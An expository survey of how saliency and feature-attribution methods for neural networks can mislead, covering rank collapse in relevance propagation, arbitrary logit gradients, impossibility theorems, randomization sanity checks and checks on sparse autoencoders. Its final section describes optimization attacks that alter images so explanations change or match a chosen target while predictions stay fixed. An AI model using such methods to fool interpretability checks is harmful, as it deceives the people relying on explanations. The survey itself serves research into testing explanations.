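Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a different fault in a larger group of methods. Several relatives of layer-wise relevance propagation pass back only positive contributions. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix $Z_l$ with no negative entries, and the map is the product of all these matrices with the relevance $r$ at the output. A long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every input vector into a multiple of the same vector $c$:

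$$Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_n\, r \;\approx\; c\,(\gamma^\top r)$$

The choice of class affects only $r$, so it changes the map only through the number $\gamma^\top r$, which makes the whole map stronger or weaker. Software removes this difference when it rescales the map for display.

Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in the layer below. One class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). One layer down, they have (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). After three layers, they have (0.504, 0.496) and (0.496, 0.504), and the two maps look the same. Negative entries in the matrices that pass relevance down can prevent this, which is why the ordinary gradient doesn't have this problem.

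The proof requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. Fully connected layers meet these conditions. Convolutional layers mix positions more slowly, and filters that cover a single position don't mix them at all, so changing the class can still brighten or dim whole regions of the saliency map in convolutional layers.

Sixt and colleagues measured this convergence by sending random relevance vectors back through VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and comparing the directions of the resulting vectors. For nearly all the modified rules they tested, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. Some of these rules pass back negative relevance, so their convergence has been measured but not proved. The basic LRP rule did not converge because it amounts to gradient times input. DeepLIFT did not converge because it lets positive and negative contributions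 affect each other. When the researchers removed that feature, it converged too.

Practitioners often mix LRP rules, but this only partly solves the problem. In VGG-16, using the basic rule for the final layers let the class change the brightness of regions but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, the maps still converged. Such weak dependence on the class is a much bigger problem for a photograph of a cat and a dog than for some other applications. Sixt and colleagues mention brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where it may do little harm because local features are informative and the image contains no competing object.

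Multiplying a saliency map by the input can also make the map look much the same whatever the network's weights are, as Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues found in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021).

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that the earlier theories describe known behaviour without predicting anything new. It proposes reading these maps as pictures of the input information that the network used, rather than as scores. This reading might explain why the maps have helped people find spurious features, but it would also mean that a bright pixel no longer counts as evidence for the class in question.

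### Logits with arbitrary gradients

Methods that use the true gradient avoid both faults, but they usually take the gradient of a logit and not of a probability. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out a cost of this choice. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function $g(x)$ to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. It does change the gradients:

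$$\frac{\exp(S_c+g)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k+g)}=\frac{\exp S_c}{\sum_k \exp S_k}, \qquad \nabla(S_c+g)=\nabla S_c+\nabla g$$

A network that takes two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, can use their values as the logits for two classes. The gradient of the first class's logit is then (1, 0). Adding $5x_2 - x_1$ to both logits gives $5x_2$ and $6x_2 - x_1$. The difference between the logits is still $x_1 - x_2$, so the network gives the same probabilities for every image. But the gradient of the first class's logit is now (0, 5), so all the importance has moved to the second pixel.

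The argument applies to any method that explains a single logit, including integrated gradients. It also applies to TCAV scores, because $g$ can depend on a layer's activations and reverse the sign of the logit's sensitivity to a concept.

Explaining the difference between two logits removes the problem, because $g$ cancels. It also answers a clearer question, such as why the network chose "husky" over "shih-tzu". The gradient of the loss is also unaffected by $g$, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, but Srinivas and Fleuret show that a tiny change to the loss function can greatly change its gradient. Adding a ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ with $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its gradient by as much as 10. The gradient is still correct, but it reflects a ripple too small to matter.

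None of this shows that ordinary training produces such a $g$. If training produced an arbitrary $g$, gradient maps would not trace objects as often as they do. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as a rough estimate of how typical an image is of its class, so the gradient marks pixels where a change would make the image more or less typical.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They trained an ordinary network and three others with added penalties, the first to improve this estimate, the second to worsen it, and the third to discourage large gradients. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels in the test images, replaced those pixels with the image's average value, and measured how well the ordinary network still classified the images. The gradients of the first and third penalized networks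 picked out unimportant pixels better than the ordinary network's gradients did. Since another network's gradients can describe the ordinary network better than its own do, such maps probably reflect the photographs as much as the network. Srinivas and Fleuret advise against using logit gradients for interpretation. They leave open why ordinary training would make logits behave this way.

### Why complete attributions can mislead about small changes

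Integrated gradients and SHAP compare the input with a baseline because the gradient only describes the effect of very small changes. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this comparison makes them unreliable for predicting how the output would respond if one feature changed, which is a common use of these methods. For example, a loan applicant may want to know whether a higher credit score would help, and a doctor may want to know whether a network's diagnosis depends on a watermark in an X-ray.

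The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. If there are several baselines, completeness is defined using the model's average output over them. Linearity means that when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, feature $j$ receives the same attribution as it would if $f_j$ were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions, as does the most widely used form of SHAP.

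With only one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Each function below equals 0 at the baseline $t = 0$ and continues in the same direction just past the input $t = 1$.

| Function | Attribution at $t = 1$ | Slope at $t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $f(t) = t$ | 1 | 1 |
| Rises to 1.5 at $t = 0.5$, then falls to 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Rises to 1 at $t = 0.5$, then stays level | 1 | 0 |
| Falls to −1 at $t = 0.5$, then rises to 0 | 0 | 2 |

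The second function's slope averages 3 over half the path and −1 over the other half, so integrated gradients gives it an average slope of 1. Someone who assumes that a positive attribution means raising the feature will raise the output would be right about the first function but wrong about the next two. The last function has an attribution of zero, although it is the most sensitive of the four at the input. Linearity extends the problem to images, because any of these functions can describe one pixel's effect in a model that sums the effects of its pixels.

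### The theorem and its proof

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's problem as a hypothesis test. The user sees the attributions $\Phi(f)$ for one input and must decide between two kinds of behaviour near it, for example whether the output rises or falls as feature $j$ increases. A decision rule $h$ gives the probability of answering "falls". Its specificity is its lowest chance of being right about any model in the rising group $\mathcal{F}_0$, and its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right about any model in the falling group $\mathcal{F}_1$:

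$$\mathrm{Spec} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_0}\big[1 - h(\Phi(f))\big], \qquad \mathrm{Sens} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_1} h(\Phi(f))$$

A perfect rule scores 1 on both. Flipping a coin scores 0.5 on both, and always answering "falls" scores 0 and 1. Any rule that ignores the attributions has scores that add up to 1. The theorem states that, for complete and linear methods, no rule can do better:

$$\mathrm{Spec} + \mathrm{Sens} \le 1$$

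For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, the proof constructs a model that has both. It keeps the function near the input fixed and adjusts the slope of a linear piece farther away until the model's output at the baseline gives the required difference. The same construction yields a rising model and a falling model with identical attributions, so the rule must treat them alike. If it outputs "falls" with probability $q$, it is right about the rising model with probability $1 - q$ and about the falling model with probability $q$.

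The construction relies on two assumptions. First, the feature must vary continuously, and at least part of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question. A black baseline meets this condition for bright pixels but not for nearly black ones, which receive almost no attribution from integrated gradients anyway. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that behave in the chosen way near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions exactly.

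The result matters because people read attributions this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival comparison. Earlier theorems showed that such failures occur near a decision boundary or at some unspecified input, while this one applies at the input the user is asking about.

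### Is the worst case typical?

One objection to the theorem is that it evaluates a method on the models where the method does worst, and training might never produce those models. Bilodeau and colleagues answer that ordinary statistical tests must meet the same worst-case standard, and that there are uncountably many counterexamples. But an uncountable set can still have probability zero, so the second answer doesn't show how often a user would go wrong.

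Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also prove a result about averages. In a simple example, the models are $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input to explain is $x = 1$. If the baseline is 0.9 half the time and −0.9 the other half, completeness gives an attribution of $0.19a - 1$, while the slope is $2a - 1$. These have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 5.3, which happens 31% of the time. For a wider family of such models, Bilodeau and colleagues find that the signs disagree between 25% and 50% of the time. However, their proof relies on a baseline that averages zero, a condition they omit from the stated result. In the example above, a single baseline of 0.9 would make the signs disagree only about 1% of the time.

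Their experiments are better evidence about trained networks. They used five tabular datasets (on wine, credit, chess, proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). They trained 10 networks on each dataset and explained 20 test examples per network. To find the true answers, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range, in 20 steps. They checked whether the network's output was higher on average when the feature was above its original value than when it was below, and whether the output varied unusually much.

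SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all five methods were close to random guessing on images.

The results on tabular data support the theorem, because simpler methods succeeded where complete ones failed. The results on images are harder to interpret. The researchers tested 10 individual pixels per image, and a 10% change in one pixel may hardly affect the output. When they tried smaller changes, the output sometimes didn't change at all. Their SHAP scores for images also came from an approximation that hides groups of pixels together. The experiments did not test whether the bright regions people usually look at are more informative than single pixels, although the theorem does extend to groups of features.

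### Ways around the theorem

In a linear model, changing a feature has the same effect everywhere, so the comparison with a baseline gives the right answer. For small enough changes, the gradient works in any model that has one. It distinguishes the first two functions in the table, giving slopes of 1 and −1. But how small the change must be depends on the network, because the gradient describes the function only as far as the next bend.

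For other questions, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the network on altered inputs. Suppose the output can change no faster than $L$ times the change in a feature, and the user wants to detect an effect of at least $\varepsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$. Their test tries $n$ random values, never raises a false alarm, and detects the effect with probability

$$1 - \Big(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Big)^n$$

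With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the effect of one pixel 92% of the time. For a watermark of ten pixels, reaching 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs, because the search covers every combination of values and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. An analyst testing one particular change, such as painting out the watermark, can make it and run the network once.

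For all four functions in the table, the attribution is exactly the change in output from the baseline, so the theorem doesn't show that integrated gradients computes the wrong quantity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces attribution failures in general to questions that the method was not designed to answer. This is a problem for saliency maps because few people who look at one want to know how the photograph differs from a black baseline image.

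### Rankings of correlated features

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider any method that ranks features by their overall importance to a model, whatever its formula. Their theorem concerns collinear features, which are features that correlate with one another, such as income and debt-to-income ratio in a lender's data. It states that no ranking can have all of these properties:

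- **faithful**: it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do;
- **stable**: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce;
- **complete**: it decides the order of every pair, which has nothing to do with attributions adding up to the output.

The proof assumes that for any two collinear features, some model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. For example, one lending model might rely more on income, while another, trained on the same data with a different random seed, relies more on the debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one of the two features first. If the ranking is also stable, it has the same order for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them.

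The proof is correct, and the proof checker Lean has verified it. But the assumption already contains most of the conclusion, so the theorem's usefulness depends on the evidence that retrained models disagree. Caraker and colleagues report unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They are less clear about when the instability stops. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1.1 and 0.9, one table gives a 48% chance that two models disagree, and another gives 0%. They also misdescribe Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy both completeness and linearity, although SHAP does.

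Caraker and colleagues derive the disagreement between models from a symmetry. If swapping two features leaves the data distribution unchanged, and swapping them inside a model gives another model of the same kind, then for every model there is an equally accurate one with the two features' attributions exchanged. Fully connected networks meet the second condition because exchanging the weights attached to two inputs gives another fully connected network.

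Image networks generally meet neither condition. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, but each has its own neighbours, so swapping two of them in every photograph would leave a detectable flaw. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so it usually cannot undo a swap at one spot. Caraker and colleagues cover neural networks only if training makes one feature in each correlated group dominant, and they label their extension to very wide networks a conjecture.

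Mirror reflection is a symmetry that does suit convolutional networks. If left and right are interchangeable in the data, reversing a network's filters and later weights from left to right produces an equally accurate network that relies on the opposite side of the image. The theorem then applies to a pixel position on the left and its counterpart on the right. But it concerns the importance of those positions over a whole dataset, and a saliency map ranks the pixels of one photograph. The result is more relevant to global rankings of concepts. If water mattered more than reeds to "waterbird" in one network, and less in another trained on the same photographs, no single ranking could be faithful to both.

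As a remedy, Caraker and colleagues average the attributions of 25 or more retrained models and report features as tied when the average cannot separate them. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, but a hospital that uses one network needs to know what that network relies on, even if a retrained one would rely on something else.

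## Tests that change the model and compare the explanations

An explanation of a network should depend on what that network has learned. Researchers can test this by altering the network and computing the explanation again. The explanation should change if the alteration erases what the network learned, and stay the same if the network's output for every image is unchanged.

### Erasing what a network learned

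Adebayo and colleagues changed the model in three ways. In cascading randomization, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, starting at the layer nearest the output and adding one layer at a time until no learned weights were left. In other runs, they randomized a single layer and kept the rest. They also trained new networks on images whose labels had been shuffled. Such a network has to memorize the labels, because nothing in an image predicts its label. The new networks matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new images.

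The researchers used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, for photographs and randomized it in 17 steps. For the test with shuffled labels, they used small networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST).

The researchers compared maps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which compare how two maps rank the pixels, one using signed scores and the other absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures window by window, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges. As a baseline for unrelated maps, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures averaged almost exactly 0.

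The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, since their maps changed substantially when the weights did. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, since their maps stayed nearly the same whether one layer, several or all of them were random. In one example, a network had learned to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays, and its guided backpropagation map was virtually indistinguishable from that of a copy with completely random weights. With shuffled labels, guided backpropagation's maps did change, but they still gave positive scores to most of a digit, so a viewer could easily have accepted them.

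Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the bird's outline was still visible after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomized. SSIM, the edge measure and the correlation of absolute values all stayed high. But the signed correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, so the signs in the maps had been scrambled even though the maps looked much the same.

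Multiplying the gradients by the input causes this. Suppose four pixels in a row have the values 0, 0, 0.9 and 0.8. Random gradients of 0.5, −1, −0.7 and 0.6 give scores of 0, 0, −0.63 and 0.48. A second random set of 1, 0.3, 0.4 and −0.9 gives scores of 0, 0, 0.36 and −0.72. In absolute values, both maps are black on the left and bright on the right, like the image.

A linear model $f(x) = w \cdot x$ shows the same thing. Its gradient map is $w$, which is pure noise if the weights are random. Integrated gradients gives $(x - x') \odot w$ for a baseline $x'$, where $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so with random weights its map is a noisy copy of the image. Adebayo and colleagues mistakenly print half of $(x - x') \odot w$. The gradient equals $w$ all along the path, so its average is $w$, and half the value would violate completeness. The mistake doesn't affect their experiments.

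### Edges without any training

An edge detector is an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. It involves no network and no training data, yet its pictures look strikingly like those of guided backpropagation. To see how a saliency method could come to act like one, Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, whose output is the sum of its ReLU units. If $a$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, the gradient at a pixel is

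$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+m}\; w_{km}$$

The image therefore affects the gradient at a pixel only by determining which units around that pixel are active. In an evenly lit area, all the units are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value.

A single row of pixels shows the effect. Suppose each unit adds −2 times the pixel to its left, 1 times its own pixel and 0.5 times the pixel to its right. The sum is −0.5 where the brightness is 1 throughout and −2.5 where it is 5 throughout. Both sums are negative, so the units there are inactive and the gradient is 0. Where the row jumps from 1 to 5, the two units beside the jump have sums of 1.5 and 5.5, so they are active. The gradient is −2 and −1 at the last two dark pixels, 1.5 and 0.5 at the first two bright ones, and 0 everywhere else, so the map marks the edge even though nobody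 trained the filter to find edges.

This map is also correct, because the untrained network's output responds only to the pixels around the jump. An outline that survives randomization is not evidence of learning, but it may still accurately describe the random network.

### Changing the network without changing its answers

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested the opposite requirement. They added the same constant to every input and adjusted the network's first-layer biases to cancel it.

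A linear model with weights $w = (2, -1)$ gives the input $x = (1, 3)$ an output of 2 − 3 = −1. Adding (5, 5) to every input raises the output by 10 − 5 = 5, so a second model with the same weights that also subtracts 5 gives each shifted input the same output as the first model gives the original. For example, its output for the shifted input (6, 8) is 12 − 8 − 5 = −1. Both models have the gradient (2, −1), but gradient times input changes from (2, −3) to (12, −8), so the feature with the larger score in absolute value changes from the second to the first.

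Kindermans and colleagues compared explanations from two versions of an MNIST network that was 98.3% accurate. One version received pixel values from 0 to 1, and the other received the same digits coded from −1 to 0. The gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for the two versions, but gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation did not. SmoothGrad's maps matched only when the method it averaged gave matching maps. Integrated gradients gave matching maps with a black baseline but not with a baseline of zeros.

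A baseline of zeros is a black image in the first coding and a white one in the second, so the failure is partly due to comparing the input with a different image. Kindermans and colleagues also made the black baseline fail by adding a checkerboard to every digit, after which the checkerboard appeared in the maps. Their baseline was a uniform image of the lowest pixel value, which no longer represents black once the checkerboard is part of the coding. If the analyst shifts the baseline along with the data, integrated gradients gives the original attributions. In the example, the baseline (0, 0) becomes (5, 5), and the attributions are still 2 × (6 − 5) = 2 and −1 × (8 − 5) = −3.

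Gradient times input has no baseline to shift, so its maps depend on how the images are stored. Kindermans and colleagues exploited this by working out a shift that made a hand-drawn cat appear as the explanation of a digit. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, which left the digit visible. The cat also appeared in the integrated gradients maps, with either baseline. They suggest normalizing the data in a way that undoes the shift, but warn that this would not protect against every transformation. A similar distortion in a model of sound or text would be much harder to spot than a cat.

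Guided backpropagation passes this test because the two networks have the same weights. But its maps differed between the two networks that compute $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ in different ways, which need different weights.

### Lost signs and black pixels

Adebayo and colleagues first reported their results in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). They concluded that networks with random weights produce explanations that are visually and quantitatively similar to those of trained networks. In a reply, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed the result for integrated gradients on MNIST to how the maps were compared.

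One problem was the black pixels, which make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. With a black baseline, their scores are always zero, and shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. If two maps of ten pixels share eight zeros and rank the other two pixels in opposite order, their correlation is still 0.98. The other problem was taking absolute values. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation between maps from the trained and randomized networks fell to 0.

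With absolute values but without the black pixels, it levelled off at about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by random vectors and comparing the results gave nearly the same figure, 0.42, so the remaining similarity came from the image itself.

Sundararajan and Taly answer the claim that the scores don't change when the network is randomized, and Adebayo and colleagues also report the signed correlation in their later paper. The criticism is less helpful to someone looking at a map. Sundararajan and Taly show positive and negative scores separately, which makes the scrambling visible. They also note that a randomized network's scores add up to almost zero, a useful warning that rescaling each map hides. They agree that visualization needs more work, because people look at the maps rather than the scores.

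Kokhlikyan and colleagues removed the multiplication by the input instead. Without it, integrated gradients maps of an Inception network looked random from the third randomized layer on, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the usual version. The maps also lost completeness, because the averaged gradients alone don't add up to the change in the output. For BERT, a language model the researchers had trained to classify the sentiment of sentences, both versions changed as soon as randomization began. Each word's score is a sum over the many entries of its vector, where positive and negative values largely cancel, so the score retains little of the input's own pattern. The researchers recommend computing maps with and without the multiplication to see how much it contributes.

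### How the task affects the result

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A random network that merely registers where the ink is would give a map of the digit, and so would a trained network under a perfect explanation method. The similarity of the two maps would therefore not be evidence against the method.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this as confounding. The task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers compute maps for, so a test on one kind of task can't separate the effect of training from the effect of the images. They therefore designed tasks on which a trained network should depend on different parts of the image than a random one. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell which digits were incomplete. In another, they placed two photographs side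 by side in random order, such as an espresso and a baboon, and labelled the pair by only one of them, the espresso.

On these tasks, guided backpropagation passed the randomization test, as did the plain gradient. Its map marked only the espresso for a network trained on the pairs, but marked both photographs for a random network and for an ImageNet network without the extra training. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish many methods.

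The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and the network for the photograph pairs was only about 77% accurate. It shows that guided backpropagation can reveal which of two objects a network has learned to ignore, but not that the method can separate two classes that the network recognizes in the same picture, where its maps for "cat" and "dog" had looked alike. It also remains true that, on the X-ray task, nobody could have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

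### Noise that passes and structure that stays

Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation do poorly in randomization tests but beat gradient methods in tests that cover up parts of the image. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) investigated this disagreement in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* and found two faults in using randomization scores to rank methods.

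The similarity measures reward noise. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, SSIM is

$$\frac{k_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{k_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2 + 2\,c_{AB}}{k_2 + v_A + v_B}$$

where $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance, $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are small constants. A method that ignored the network and drew fresh random dots each time would have a covariance of about zero. Its SSIM would then be close to zero, which counts as an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so part of their success may come from this.

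The other fault is that randomizing the top layers of a network leaves much of its behaviour unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so a faithful map must leave the lake dark before and after randomization. When Binder and colleagues kept the first 12 layers of VGG-16 and randomized the others, faces, hats and the outline of a fish stayed prominent, while grass and water stayed dark.

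Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one activation is ten times another, and random weights connect both to a unit in the next layer. When the stronger one contributes positively, the weaker one contributes more only about 3% of the time. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When the researchers randomized one late layer of ResNet-34, the logits of the 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with their old values. The explanation hardly changed, which was appropriate given that correlation.

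A larger change in the map is therefore not always better. Binder and colleagues accept that an explanation should change when the network's behaviour changes. They argue that the similarity score can show whether randomization affected a map, but can't be used to rank methods. Their argument about retained structure is weaker once all the weights are random, because no trained lower layers remain to supply that structure.

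### Revised randomization tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two fixes. The Smooth version of the test averages the maps of 50 noisy copies of an image before comparing them, so that noise does less to improve a method's score. It also randomizes the network from the bottom up. This made gradient methods look worse and slightly narrowed the gap between methods. On VGG-16, the largest difference in SSIM between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34.

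The Efficient version drops the comparison of maps. It sorts a map's scores into bins and computes their entropy $\xi$, which is low when most scores fall into a few bins and high when they are spread evenly. The result is the relative increase in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. If the original map's scores fall into two bins and one bin holds 90% of them, the entropy is 0.33. If randomization spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the result is about 1.1.

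The Efficient test ranked guided backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the best-known findings. No method was best on every dataset and network. Hedström and colleagues also included a control method that assigns random scores and should therefore rank last. The control ranked lower in the Efficient test than in the original, but in some settings it still ranked slightly above Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or a version of layer-wise relevance propagation.

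Entropy also has a weakness, because it ignores where the pixels are. If randomization moved a bright patch from a bird's head to its tail without altering the scores, the result would be 0, even though the explanation now highlighted a different part of the bird.

Hedström and colleagues also measured the tests' reliability, or how stable their results are under slight disturbances and how clearly they change under severe ones. On a scale where a perfect test would score 1, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the revisions between 0.53 and 0.74. Each revision beat the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but often by less than the variation between repeated runs.

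The test is still useful as a yes-or-no check, but a failure is more informative than a pass. Even random dots pass, and Hedström and colleagues note that every method they tested does too, because every map changed at least somewhat. A clear failure shows that what the viewer sees in the map does not come from training. The proofs about random filters explain why this happens for guided backpropagation. An analyst can run the check on a single image by computing a second map from a randomized copy of the model and discounting whatever appears in both maps.

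### Randomization tests on newer methods

Researchers now routinely run the test when they introduce a method. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both random weights and shuffled labels to networks that locate and name objects. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) includes the Efficient version of the test in a benchmark for satellite and aerial images.

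*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomized an image transformer layer by layer and compared the maps from before and after. They had little similarity by rank correlation and somewhat more by ordinary correlation. The paper takes the low similarity to suggest that the maps mark the regions the model actually uses, but the test can't support that conclusion, for the reason Binder and colleagues gave.

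*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tested a method that explains the similarity a network computes between two inputs, here pictures of a bee and a fly. Randomizing any one of three layers lowered the new map's correlation with the original to about 0.1, but randomizing a fourth lowered it only to 0.92. Either the explanation fails to reflect that layer's role or the layer matters little to the comparison, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone.

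### Random transformers and sparse autoencoders

An important recent use of this idea is in testing sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of features from a language model's activations. People usually judge a feature by whether a person or another language model can describe what activates it. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a good score on this measure shows that the model being studied has learned anything. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

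A Llama model with 70 billion parameters described 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each description to judge whether the words marked in other passages activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between the trained and random versions. They were close to chance only in a control that gave the model new random noise for each occurrence of a word. Measures of how well the autoencoders reconstructed the activations were also often similar for trained and random models.

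However, the random models had simpler features. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random models it stayed low because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe accurately, but even an untrained network can distinguish words.

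Such scores do sometimes separate trained models from random ones. Bricken and colleagues had found this with a one-layer model, and Heap and colleagues also saw lower scores for random versions of their smallest models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks preserve, or even strengthen, a sparse structure already present in text, but they don't settle the cause.

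Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, the dictionary's directions were random and stayed fixed during training. In another, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In a third, the weights that decide when a feature becomes active were random and fixed. On Google's Gemma 2 model, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 at detecting known concepts with single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 at using features to make targeted edits to the model's behaviour.

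Training still adjusted everything outside the restricted part of these autoencoders, so they were not wholly random. The cosine limit of 0.8 also leaves more freedom than it may seem to, because a direction can meet it and still have a cosine of 0.6 with something it has learned. But the results show that high scores on these measures can't establish that an autoencoder has found the model's own features.

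An experiment with artificial data supports this. Korznikov and colleagues built activations from 3,200 known directions, some active far more often than others, and trained four kinds of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all of them among the most frequently active, and the fourth recovered 43%.

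## Experiments that deliberately manipulate the explanation

Researchers have also tried to make explanations misleading without changing the network's answers. They have altered the image, the pictures that define a concept, or the network itself. Most of these results require someone who wants to mislead and has access to one of the three. A few of the problems could also arise for an honest analyst. Random noise changed saliency maps and concept scores, and a check on an ordinary network raised doubts about feature visualization.

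### Changing the image

The example of a doctor who gets different maps for two indistinguishable pathology images comes from Ghorbani and colleagues, who tested how easily someone could produce such pairs. For an image $x$ with the map $I(x)$, they searched for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

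and leaves the predicted label unchanged. $D$ measures how much the map changes, and the condition means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. In their main examples $\varepsilon$ was 8, on the usual scale from 0 to 255. One version of $D$ rewarded lower scores for the pixels that had ranked highest. Another rewarded moving the map's centre of mass, and a third rewarded concentrating the scores in a chosen region.

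The researchers used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, had labelled correctly. They computed maps with the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. They compared the maps from before and after the manipulation by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. As a control, they raised or lowered every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ at random.

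With the control alone at $\varepsilon = 8$, fewer than 300 of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, for each of the three methods. The deliberate perturbations reduced both measures much further, yet they changed no labels and had little effect on the network's confidence. In one targeted example, the brightest part of the map moved from a truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to manipulate.

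The overlap of the top pixels is a strict measure, because shifting a bright patch by a few pixels can sharply reduce it even if the map looks the same to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, whereas the deliberate perturbations could move the bright area to a different object. Ordinary noise is therefore a problem mainly for people who rely on the ranking of individual pixels.

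An attacker can also choose the whole map. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimizes

$$\|h(x') - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x') - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the map, $h^t$ is the target map, $g$ is the network's output for all classes, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two goals. They tested six methods on VGG-16, with 100 images per method: the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation and a relative of it called pattern attribution. The target was usually the map of another photograph, so a picture of a dog might receive the map of a cat. In one example, the map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

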